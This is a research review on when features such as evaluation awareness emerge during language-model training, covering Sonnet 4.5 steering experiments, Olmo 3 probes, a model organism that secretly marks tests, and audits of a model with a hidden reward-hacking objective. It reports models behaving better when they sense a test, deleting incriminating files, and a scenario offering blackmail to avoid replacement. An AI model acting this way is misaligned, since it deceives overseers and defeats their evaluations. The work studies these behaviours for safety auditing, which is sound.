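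The final Sonnet 4.5 called the honeypot scenarios tests more often than earlier snapshots or the older Claude Sonnet 4 did. Amplification raised the rate further and often made the remark come earlier in the response. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 analysed a scenario about altering files without commenting on its design, while the amplified model wrote that the scenario seemed designed to put it under pressure. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may represent a test even when it is unlikely to mention one. Amplification could also produce these results without such a representation, because it applies to every token. A model that had only become more inclined to talk about tests would mention them more often under amplification, whether or not it had recognised this particular one.

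This technique could help date behaviours that are still rare, because it needs no dictionary or labels. But the choice of α acts as another threshold. In the invented example, the later model reaches a 50% onset when α is 1 but is far from it when α is 0.

### Suppressing the features

The team tested whether these representations affect behaviour by steering Sonnet 4.5 away from 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were SAE features: the four in the table and six more on themes such as fantasy and living in a simulation. The other four were differences between paired statements, such as one calling the scenario fictional and one calling it real.

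The main test used 100 honeypot prompts. Without steering, the model mentioned testing in over 80% of its responses and never took a misaligned action. Suppressing any of the vectors made such mentions less common, and suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of responses. Steering along ten random SAE features at the same strength reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions, so general damage from steering doesn't explain the result. With 100 prompts, though, 1% is a single response, and most of the vectors led to misaligned actions in between zero and 5% of responses, so only the largest effects stand out clearly from the random features.

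| Test | Mentions of testing | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, after suppression | Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0 | at most 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0 | at most a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0 | 0 | not given |

The effect depends on the test. On the honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved slightly less often than Sonnet 4 even in the worst case, and on research sabotage it misbehaved far less often. Evaluation awareness can therefore explain part of the improvement over Sonnet 4, but probably not most of it.

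In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and said nothing about a test. With a vector for testing suppressed, it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This may mean that unstated awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. Anthropic also considers the possibility that steering had degraded the model's reasoning.

The team repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot, which mentioned tests less often and occasionally misbehaved even without steering. Suppression had a stronger effect on this snapshot. Almost all the vectors reduced mentions of testing to zero, and misaligned actions on the honeypots sometimes became more common than in Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that the model later improved in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

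Between the early and final snapshots, the features became more active, but suppressing them had less effect on behaviour. This makes the representation hard to date, because the two measures imply opposite trends in its importance. One possible reason for the smaller effect is that the representation had become too strong for the same amount of steering to cancel. Measuring how much of it remained after steering in each snapshot would help test this explanation.

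Steering also doesn't show how much the features matter when nobody interferes with them. To test that, the researchers took ten of the earlier snapshot's responses to each honeypot prompt. They couldn't use the final model because too many of its responses mentioned testing. Among responses that didn't mention it, the features' activity predicted misalignment weakly, though better than chance. Activity on the prompts alone was an even weaker predictor. The features therefore explain only a small part of why the model behaved well on one attempt and badly on another.

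### A change without a date

Identifying a feature's onset requires a series of checkpoints and a threshold, and comparing two snapshots provides neither. Suppose a feature's average activity is 0.2 in the early snapshot and 0.6 in the final one. It could have risen steadily, jumped when a new set of RL tasks entered training, or reached 0.9 and then fallen back. In each case the feature already existed in the early snapshot, so its onset came before the first measurement.

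Anthropic similarly suspects that Sonnet 4.5 could recognise evaluations from near the start of post-training, and that this recognition then became more salient. As support, it cites tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at identifying evaluations when asked to.

The cause of the increase is also uncertain. The honeypot scenarios closely resembled some of the model's training data, so it may have learned to recognise that style. Anthropic did not train its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, on prompts of this kind, according to the model's system card as quoted in *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*. The company also removed parts of the training process that had accidentally encouraged reasoning about tests. But *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI,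 quotes the same card as reporting that stated awareness still rose during training, to about the level of Sonnet 4.5. Training on such prompts therefore can't be the only cause, unless something else in the new training process replaced it.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that stated awareness of testing rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental RL run. Because the increase happened within one run, we can link it to a particular stage of training, which we couldn't do by comparing two released models. But the figures only measure what the model wrote, so RL may have taught it to recognise tests, or to mention tests it could already recognise.

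OpenAI places this behaviour in a broader category it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about oversight or feedback outside the scenario it was given. The company recommends studying metagaming throughout training, partly because models may stop expressing it legibly in their written reasoning. A developer who looked only at the end of training could then find that a model rarely mentioned being tested and wrongly conclude that it rarely recognised tests.

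There are already signs that models recognise tests without mentioning them. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI's tests of two Claude models. When AISI asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, so counting only those mentions would suggest that awareness had fallen, while the answers to the direct question suggest that it had risen.

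Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more stated awareness of being tested than in prior models. Stated awareness has fallen between other releases, so how often a model mentions tests is a poor guide to when it began to represent them.

### Four snapshots of Olmo 3

Open models let researchers compare training stages. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied four checkpoints each of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models: the base model, the model after SFT, the model after DPO, and the finished reasoning model, Think.

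At each point they built a difference-of-means probe from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They then used it to separate prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from prompts in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

The probe already separated the two groups in the base models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Its performance improved after SFT and changed little after that. The probe's direction also changed mostly between the base model and SFT. In both models, the directions after SFT, DPO and reasoning training had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another (angles of less than 4°). Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7B model (about 44°) and 0.83 in the 32B model (about 34°).

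Heidari and colleagues conclude that SFT is central to shaping how a model represents evaluation. But Reblitz-Richardson's moral subspace changed in almost the same way in Olmo 3 7B, rotating by 41° during SFT and staying there through the later stages. If the representations of two unrelated properties rotate by similar amounts at the same stage, SFT may have rotated much of what the model represents, with no special effect on evaluation awareness. Measuring a few control directions for neutral properties, such as the language of a text, would show whether that happened.

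The researchers read the activation at the last token of a chat template. A base model has rarely seen such a template, so measuring there may also exaggerate the change, as with the refusal direction.

To measure stated awareness, the team had each snapshot answer 1,000 MASK prompts three times. GPT-5.4 then scored the answers 0 for no awareness, 1 for weak or ambiguous signs, 2 for explicit awareness, or 3 for strategic adaptation to the test.

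| Share of answers | Base | SFT | DPO | Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, any sign of awareness (1–3) | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 7B, explicit or strategic (2–3) | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 32B, any sign of awareness (1–3) | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| 32B, explicit or strategic (2–3) | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The increase after SFT consists entirely of weak or ambiguous remarks. Explicit awareness was rare throughout and slightly more common in the base models, though each figure is based on at most 16 answers out of 3,000. The base models also answered directly, whereas the finished models reasoned first, which gave them more room to remark on the prompt. Stated awareness appears to begin mainly during SFT if the cut-off is a score of 1, but it does not increase if the cut-off is 2.

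On individual prompts, the correlation between the probe scores and the judge's scores stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, including the four from other families. Random directions did about as well in most models.

Steering towards the evaluation side of the direction made the models mention tests more. It raised the average score on the three-point scale by up to 0.7 in the 7B Think model, but by only 0.2 in the 32B model. This shows that the direction can influence what a model writes, but the effect is unsurprising under strong steering because the direction comes partly from the word "evaluator".

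The effects of steering grew at every stage of training in the 7B model. In the 32B model, they were largest in the base version, smaller after SFT and DPO, and larger again in Think, which contradicts the statement in the study's abstract that they grow at every stage. Steering had some effect on every snapshot, so an onset defined by steering would fall in or before the base model at both sizes.

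If the probe really detects evaluation, Olmo 3 had learned the distinction by the end of pretraining. A single base snapshot can't show when it learned this, but one possible source is the instruction data and reasoning traces added during midtraining. For SFT, cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* is a public re-creation of the first 100 steps, with checkpoints every 25 steps, made for tracing when stated awareness emerges. It could show whether the model begins to mention tests within a few dozen updates, as one would expect if it is imitating such remarks in the SFT examples.

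### A test, or the look of a test?

Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions or fixed templates, so a probe that separates them from chat messages may have learned only to detect their format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with four groups of prompts that varied purpose and format independently. One group contained ordinary user requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, without any suggestion of a test.

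The standard probe was trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, matched for length. A second probe was trained on all four groups, so it could not succeed by using format alone. The table shows how many prompts each probe classified as evaluations at one layer. Results at other layers were similar.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
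| Test items in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe evidently tracks layout. When the user requests were rewritten in a formal academic tone, without a benchmark template, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. Running such a probe on a series of checkpoints would show when the model began to represent the layout of benchmarks. That could happen very early in training, since a lettered list of options is easy to recognise.

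Devbunova takes the second probe's success as a sign that models can also represent the context itself. The conversational test items weaken this conclusion because they were opening lines from a single dialogue benchmark, and such a line contains nothing that shows it comes from a test. A probe that classifies all of them correctly has probably learned to recognise the dataset.

Neither probe flagged any prompt from two safety-test sets of harmful requests, yet Anthropic's evidence of evaluation awareness came mainly from safety tests. The probes may be measuring a representation related to exam questions, and Anthropic's research one related to scenarios staged to tempt the model. These could emerge at different times.

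The format problem affects the studies of training unequally. Heidari and colleagues fitted their probe on pairs with matching style and length, so it is less likely to have learned layout from them. But they tested it on MASK and WildChat, which differ in topic, style and length, so the probe's improvement after SFT could partly be due to the model representing those differences better. Anthropic compared snapshots on identical text, so a difference in format can't explain why a feature activated more strongly in the final model. However, the final model may have become more sensitive to how the prompt looked, as the feature for machine-generated text suggests.

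Whether sensitivity to artificial-looking prompts counts as evaluation awareness depends on why one is asking. If a model behaves better whenever a prompt looks artificial, its test results are misleading even if it has no concept of a test. But the problem would be easier to fix than if the model had that concept, because more realistic prompts would remove the cue.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

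Checking any of these tools requires knowing which prompts the model took for tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to build a model that reveals this. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that write the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then taught the model, using SFT and DPO on edited responses, to keep writing the sign but stop reasoning about tests or the sign.

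With a system prompt identifying it as one of the fictional models, it marked 99.7% of questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU, 14.8% of WildChat prompts and 5.0% of harmful requests from HarmBench. Adding a statement that this was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%. With a statement that this was not an evaluation, the model marked fewer than 1% of prompts on every dataset tested. The sign therefore depends on the idea of evaluation, but without such statements the model mostly gives it in response to exam-like cues, and not to the suspicious intent that the original Qwen sometimes remarked on.

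The team then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They tested ten probes, all fitted on the original Qwen. The probes worked best just before the model began to reason, where the top probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best of the ten probes | Probe from 16 contrasting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.477 |
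| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The high scores on BBH mean little, because the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign there with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the best probe worked only on WildChat. Choosing the best of ten probes after seeing their results also makes the median look better than it would on new data.

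The probe from 16 pairs comes from earlier work by Hua and colleagues, whose design Heidari and colleagues also used for their Olmo probes. Here it did no better than chance on three of the four benchmarks. But when the model was steered along the same direction, it marked 40.8% of HarmBench prompts, up from 5.0%. As in Olmo 3, a direction that could change what the model wrote was a poor predictor of what it would write without steering.

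Two newer tools did not solve the problem. The Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into the words it tends to promote later in the network, reached a median of 0.717. Activation Oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, reached 0.632. Both were close to chance on the Triggers benchmark.

These scores may underestimate what the activations contain. Every tool was built on the original model and applied to the fine-tuned one, so the probes were frozen. Training on some 90 million tokens of synthetic documents could have rotated the relevant direction. The researchers had a good reason not to refit the probes on the fine-tuned model, since a refitted probe might simply learn to predict the sign. But with this design, the low scores could mean either that the tools are weak or that the representation moved.

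The sign is also an imperfect label. In scenarios with tool use, the model rarely wrote it even when told that it was being evaluated, so its absence there is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise a test.

Checkpoints from the model organism's training would help to separate these explanations. If the probes predicted the original Qwen's remarks about tests well but gradually got worse during fine-tuning, the direction probably moved. If they already predicted poorly at the first checkpoint, they would also be unreliable for dating when the original model came to represent that it was being tested.

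## How far can an emergence date be trusted?

Even a tool that measures the right property can date its emergence incorrectly. Some errors are specific to one method. A crosscoder can erase a weak early feature, a probe can respond to a prompt's format, and a truth probe can track the answer the model plans to give. Other errors affect every method, and researchers can estimate or test for most of these.

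### The gap between checkpoints

A feature's onset lies somewhere between the last checkpoint without it and the first one with it. The last eight snapshots that Ge and colleagues used are about 13,700 steps apart, from step 47,000 to step 143,000. A feature that first appears in one of them could have formed at any point in the preceding 29 billion tokens, which is nearly a tenth of Pythia's training.

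Wide gaps between checkpoints also make it hard to say how much warning a feature would have given. Suppose a feature appears between steps 10,000 and 20,000, and the behaviour it supports between steps 20,000 and 30,000. The feature came first, but its lead could be anything from almost nothing to almost 20,000 steps. If both appear within the same gap, even their order is unknown.

Where more checkpoints exist, a researcher can test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Four tests narrow a gap of 13,700 steps to about 1,000, the spacing of Pythia's public checkpoints. This search works well only if the feature stays once it has formed.

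Some features don't stay, and a short-lived one can fall entirely between two checkpoints. If its start has nothing to do with the schedule of checkpoints, and it lives for less than one gap, then:

chance of missing it = 1 − (lifetime / gap)

A feature that lasts 3,000 steps has a 70% chance of being missed when checkpoints are 10,000 steps apart. The chance is 78% with the late snapshots of Ge and colleagues, and 92.5% with the 40,000-step gaps of Stecher and colleagues. With gaps this long, a study can rule out a lasting feature, but not one that appeared briefly during training and then disappeared.

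### The choice of cut-off

The emergence date of a slowly forming feature depends heavily on the cut-off. Suppose a feature's relative decoder norm at step t is 1 − e^(−t/T), which rises quickly at first and then levels off near 1. The table gives the step at which the norm crosses each of four cut-offs for a fast feature (T = 2,000) and a slow one (T = 40,000).

| Cut-off | Fast feature | Slow feature |
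|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 450 | 8,900 |
| 0.3 | 710 | 14,300 |
| 0.5 | 1,390 | 27,700 |
| 0.7 | 2,410 | 48,200 |

All four cut-offs place the emergence of the fast feature within the first 2% of training. For the slow feature, the dates span almost 40,000 steps, and nothing in the data makes one of them correct. A range, such as "between steps 8,900 and 27,700 for cut-offs from 0.2 to 0.5", is therefore more accurate than a single date.

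Measurement error has a larger effect on slow features for the same reason:

error in the date ≈ error in the measure / slope of the curve

At a cut-off of 0.3, an error of 0.05 in the norm moves the fast feature's date by about 140 steps and the slow feature's by about 2,900. Measurement error also affects dates based on behaviour. A refusal rate near 50%, measured on 60 prompts, has a 95% interval of about 13 percentage points either way. If the rate is rising by one point per thousand steps, the date it passes 50% is uncertain by about 13,000 steps in each direction.

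Cut-offs can also create an apparent pattern across a whole group of features. As noted earlier, the definition of a persistent carrier makes features that start early more likely to qualify. In Pythia-160M, requiring carriers to be stable at five of six checkpoints instead of four raised the share present at step 1,000 from 73% to 86%. Stecher and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the early start is real, but the stricter rule would have raised the share whether or not it was.

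### Would another dictionary contain the feature?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features even when they differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% of the features in an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, were shared across seeds. It also reports that TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active, depended more on the seed than SAEs with a sparsity penalty. Several of the training studies described earlier used TopK SAEs.

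In the most detailed test, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few features were close to that figure. Many reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

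The rate is far higher than 30%, perhaps because the dictionaries were one-eighth the size, though the models and matching rules also differed.

This matters for any study that trains a separate SAE at each checkpoint. Suppose a feature is in the model at both of two checkpoints, and each new dictionary has the same independent chance of containing it. If every dictionary trained at the earlier checkpoint misses it, the researcher will record a birth that never happened. These are the chances of that:

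| Chance that a dictionary contains the feature | One dictionary | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.01% | under 0.001% |
| 75% | 25% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% |

Three dictionaries per checkpoint would nearly eliminate false births for most features, but even five would help little with the unstable group. So before treating a feature's absence as evidence that it hasn't yet emerged, a researcher should retrain the dictionary at the checkpoint where the feature was found and see how often it reappears. The chance of recovering it may still be lower at earlier checkpoints, where it is weaker or less often active.

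False deaths arise in the same way, and they add up over a long series. If each dictionary has a 95% chance of containing a feature, the feature will appear at all six checkpoints in a series only 74% of the time. If the chance is 75%, it will do so only 18% of the time. Stecher and colleagues found similar numbers of carriers with other seeds, but these may not have been the same features each time.

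How worrying this is for safety research depends on which features are unstable. In GPT-2, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Features for refusal or deception are also rare in ordinary text. But most unstable features responded to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions and in 11.3% of those for stable features. Removing unstable features also damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features. A feature for a broad idea such as harm is therefore more likely to be reproducible than its rarity alone would suggest, but researchers would need to check this for each feature.

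### How much data the dictionary needs

The amount of text used to train an SAE also affects its features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They did not set out to vary the seed. In two of the three matched pairs printed as examples, the feature has the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. If so, SAEs with different seeds would probably agree less than these did.

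Among BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, only 2.2% of features in the SAE trained on 5 million tokens had a close counterpart in the reference SAE, defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. At 50 million tokens, 28.9% did. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference. Good reconstruction is necessary for dating features, but it doesn't show that another SAE would contain the same features.

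Stecher and colleagues used at most about a twentieth of the smallest amount in this comparison. Their matching by firing pattern may be less strict than matching by direction, so the low percentages don't apply directly to their study. Still, those percentages are a reason to doubt the study's individual births and deaths more than its overall pattern.

Ghosh and colleagues also show how much the cut-off for a match matters. For Qwen3-8B at 50 million tokens, 72.8% of features had a counterpart in the other dictionary at a cut-off of 0.3, 49.5% at 0.5 and 18.2% at 0.7. Both dictionaries came from the same model, but someone who mistook them for two checkpoints would have concluded that between 27% and 82% of the features were new, depending on the cut-off.

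A simple control for any study that matches separate dictionaries is to match two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint. Suppose 40% of the features at step 10,000 have no partner at step 1,000. If matching two dictionaries for step 10,000 leaves 35% of the features in each without a partner, the comparison gives little evidence that new features emerged between the two steps.

A second control is needed to measure how closely features match by chance. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, a random direction's best match among 16,384 others has a cosine similarity of about 0.14, well below any of these cut-offs. Real activations vary mostly along fewer dimensions, so chance matches between real features will be somewhat closer. Matching against a dictionary for a randomised network would show how much closer.

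### Features in untrained networks

Randomised networks are also a useful check on whether a feature reflects learning at all. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) focused on this question in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the same models at step 0, and on copies whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size.

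A language model then described a sample of 100 features from each SAE. To score each description, a model read passages with certain words marked and judged whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In the larger models, features from random networks often scored about as well as those from trained ones, but the gap was wider in the smallest models.

Heap and colleagues ran a further control that helps explain this. They gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word occurred, so that two occurrences of "bomb" had nothing in common, and scores fell to near chance. Even an untrained network produces similar activations for repeated copies of a word, and that similarity is apparently enough for an SAE to find a feature that responds to "bomb" and for a language model to describe it correctly.

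A clear label at an early checkpoint is weak evidence that the model has learned anything. Stecher and colleagues report that about a third of carriers were already weakly active at step 0, and suggest that early training amplifies structure present in the random weights. Much of this structure may instead come from the text and be passed on by the random network. This may also be true of the initialization features that Ge and colleagues saw fading during training. When such a feature fades, the model may only have stopped passing on a word's identity in its original form.

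The random networks lacked abstract features. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, whereas features in random networks responded to only one or a few words at every depth. A harm feature that is active on many differently worded requests that share no distinctive words is therefore unlikely to come from the text alone. A researcher can make the test stricter by running the whole procedure on the step-0 model and counting the feature as present only once it does better than the best feature found there.

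### Would another training run give the same date?

Nearly every emergence date so far comes from a single training run. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied how much runs differ by training nine more versions of each of five Pythia models, which range from 14 to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed in their initial weights and in the order of their training text.

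Probes for seven simple linguistic properties, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic, began to improve at around step 1,000 in every model size and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000, with little difference between runs. Emergence dates for such properties probably repeat across runs to within a factor of ten or better.

More precise dates may not. The team also divided each run into phases, using statistics of the weights such as their overall size and spread. A statistical model assigned every checkpoint to one of five states, without looking at behaviour or features. These are the average steps at which the runs moved from one state to the next, with standard deviations, for the two sizes that Stecher and colleagues studied:

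| Transition | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 22,600 |
| Second | 18,000 ± 800 | 35,000 ± 24,100 |
| Third | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 73,000 ± 20,900 |
| Fourth | 100,000 ± 1,600 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

In the smaller model, the dates agree to within a few thousand steps. In the larger one, the first three vary by more than 20,000 steps, even with two of the ten runs excluded, both of which had loss spikes. The standard deviation of the first transition's date is larger than its average, so most runs probably made the transition early and a few very late. Someone with only one run couldn't tell whether its transition was early or late.

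These phases describe weights, and van der Wal and colleagues leave to later work whether they are related to when circuits form. They cite research that found several circuits emerging between 2 and 10 billion tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. That is good evidence that the timing doesn't depend much on size, but it doesn't show whether the timing would be the same if a model of the same size were trained again.

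Their closest result to a safety-relevant property concerns gender bias. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models began to learn grammatical gender and shifted suddenly towards words for men. Bias scores varied widely between runs, which the team attributes mostly to unreliable benchmarks. Emergence dates can also vary because of the measure rather than the training, and measuring the same run twice with different prompts would help to separate these causes.

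The importance of variation between training runs depends on what the date is for. An auditor who wants to know when a concealment feature formed in one particular model needs only that model's history, and the date isn't wrong just because another run might have gone differently. A developer who wants to predict when the next model will acquire such a feature needs to know how much the date varies between runs. Nobody has yet measured that variation for refusal, deception or evaluation awareness.

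### Labels and missing features

Researchers usually label a feature from the text that activates it in the finished model, then apply the label to the feature's whole history. Stecher and colleagues had a second language model label 20 of their carriers without seeing the first labels, and its labels agreed with the first ones for 18. But the examples came from the end of training, so the agreement doesn't show that the labels were right at step 1,000.

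Features matched between dictionaries may not mean the same thing. Ghosh and colleagues give an example of a matched pair with moderately similar directions, taken from two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. An automatic description of one feature mentioned medical topics such as cancer, while the description of the other mentioned mathematical expressions and code. A more closely aligned pair had nearly identical descriptions, both about comparative words such as those followed by "than".

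A researcher can check when a feature's final label begins to fit by using Heap and colleagues' scoring method to score that label at each checkpoint, on text that wasn't used to write it. A feature labeled "harm" is then dated to the first checkpoint at which the label predicts its activity well. This doesn't work with a crosscoder's shared activities, because they are the same at every checkpoint. The researcher would instead need to refit a probe at each one.

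Conversely, a feature missing from a dictionary may still be present in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that although unstable features rarely reappeared individually, together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every SAE. Similarly, two maps of one plane can both describe every point without sharing an axis, if one uses north and east and the other uses northeast and northwest. An SAE may divide a concept among several features, so that no single feature represents it.

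However, the shared region is equivalent to about 60% of the available dimensions, so a concept's direction could easily lie mostly within it by chance. This result therefore doesn't show that any particular missing feature was already present. A probe refitted at the earlier checkpoint tests that more directly. If it detects the property, and does so better than a probe on the untrained network, the dictionary missed information that was already there.

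### What a credible date should report

Ghosh and colleagues ask for explicit checks of reproducibility whenever a study treats individual features as scientific objects. For a claim about when a feature emerged, the minimum should be:

- Several dictionary seeds at the checkpoints on either side of the claimed date, with the number of dictionaries that contained the feature.
- A null for matching, which gives the share of features that go unmatched between two dictionaries for one checkpoint, and the share that match a randomised network.
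- A causal test, such as ablation or steering, done the same way at every checkpoint and given an onset date of its own.
- An interval that covers both the gap between checkpoints and a reasonable range of cut-offs.
- A fixed set of prompts for all checkpoints, large enough that sampling error doesn't dominate the date.

Probe studies can replace the dictionary seeds with several independent sets of fitting examples.

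A claim that met this standard might be that a harm feature appeared between steps 8,000 and 28,000, for cut-offs from 0.2 to 0.5. All five dictionaries would contain the feature at step 30,000 and none would at step 2,000, where a refitted probe would do no better than one on the untrained network. Removing the feature would first reduce refusals between steps 40,000 and 41,000, with the same 500 prompts used throughout. That date would be sound for one model, but a developer would need to see it repeat in a second model before planning the next training run around it.

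## What does the training history show that the finished model does not?

Even a reliable date for when a feature or circuit emerged is worth finding only if an auditor can learn something from it that they can't learn from the finished model. There are five main arguments that the training history provides such information, and they require different numbers of checkpoints.

| Argument for examining the history | Checkpoints needed |
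|---|---|
| A date ties a feature to a training stage, and so to a likely cause | One before the stage and one after |
| Some features disappear before training ends | Many |
| Features that look alike at the end can differ in history and importance | Many |
| An earlier checkpoint may be easier to test, because it recognises tests less often | One earlier checkpoint |
| Early detection leaves time to change the data or go back | Many, examined while training is still running |

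A simpler alternative to all five is to study only the finished model. People will use that model, so its faults matter however they arose, and an auditor needs only one set of weights. Auditors have also found a good deal this way.

### What auditors can find in a finished model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had teams who didn't know the objective look for it. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the exercise as a test of whether auditors could succeed using behavioural tests, interpretability and analysis of the training data. The organisers of such an exercise know the answer, so they can tell whether an audit succeeded. In a real audit, finding nothing could mean that the model is safe or that the search was poor.

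The target was the original model organism, which Sheshadri and colleagues later rebuilt in Llama. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. As in the replica, synthetic documents described biases of reward models. The original's documents presented these biases as the findings of an invented Oxford paper and were part of its pretraining data. SFT and RL then taught the model to exploit most of the biases secretly.

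According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes in auditing this model depended crucially on access to its training data. The auditors therefore needed some record of its training, though not its checkpoints. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in the same paper, reduce the need for that data.

An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The first, V, takes a single activation a and writes a description of it in words. The second, R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises:

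loss = ‖a − R(V(a))‖²

A description that leaves out important information makes the activation harder to rebuild, so V learns to write informative ones. The NLAs in the paper explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. But the loss doesn't require each statement to be true, and the descriptions often contain invented details, such as a historical source that the text never mentions. The researchers therefore trust general themes more than specifics, and trust a claim more when it recurs over several tokens.

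Auditing agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used different sets of tools to look for the root cause of the organism's behaviour. Agents with an NLA could find it without any training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. SAEs trained on general text didn't reliably help. They had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

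The NLA had an unusual advantage, though, because it started as a copy of the organism and its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented paper. Its mentions of the paper may have come from that knowledge as well as from the activation. An auditor can still use these mentions as clues. The layer also mattered, since an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models.

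Anthropic also used an NLA in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined without mentioning a test, but the NLA described it as thinking the scenario felt constructed to manipulate it. To measure unstated awareness more widely, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. The rate on ordinary coding sessions was 4% (2 of 50), and both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations.

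These rates are useful for comparing evaluations but not for measuring the strength of the model's test awareness, because the 50-token rule is arbitrary. On the blackmail test, the NLA even detected awareness less often than it appeared in the model's output, probably because 50 tokens are a small part of a long response. The result still strongly supports final-model audits, because a single checkpoint was enough to detect awareness that the model's output did not reveal.

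### From a date to a cause

The auditing agents' results are also an argument for finding out when features emerge. Agents that could search only the organism's pretraining data did better than those that could also search its SFT and RL data. The agents with access to all the data mostly searched the post-training data, apparently because they assumed that misalignment comes from there, but the documents about the Oxford paper were in the pretraining data.

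The agents would probably have searched the right place first if they had known that the model learned about reward-model biases during pretraining. A checkpoint from before post-training would have been enough to establish this. But nobody gave the agents this information, so whether it would have helped is untested.

The model learned to exploit the biases during SFT and RL, so the date the behaviour appeared would have misleadingly suggested that post-training was the only cause. A behaviour often has several causes from different stages of training, and its onset may mark only the last of them.

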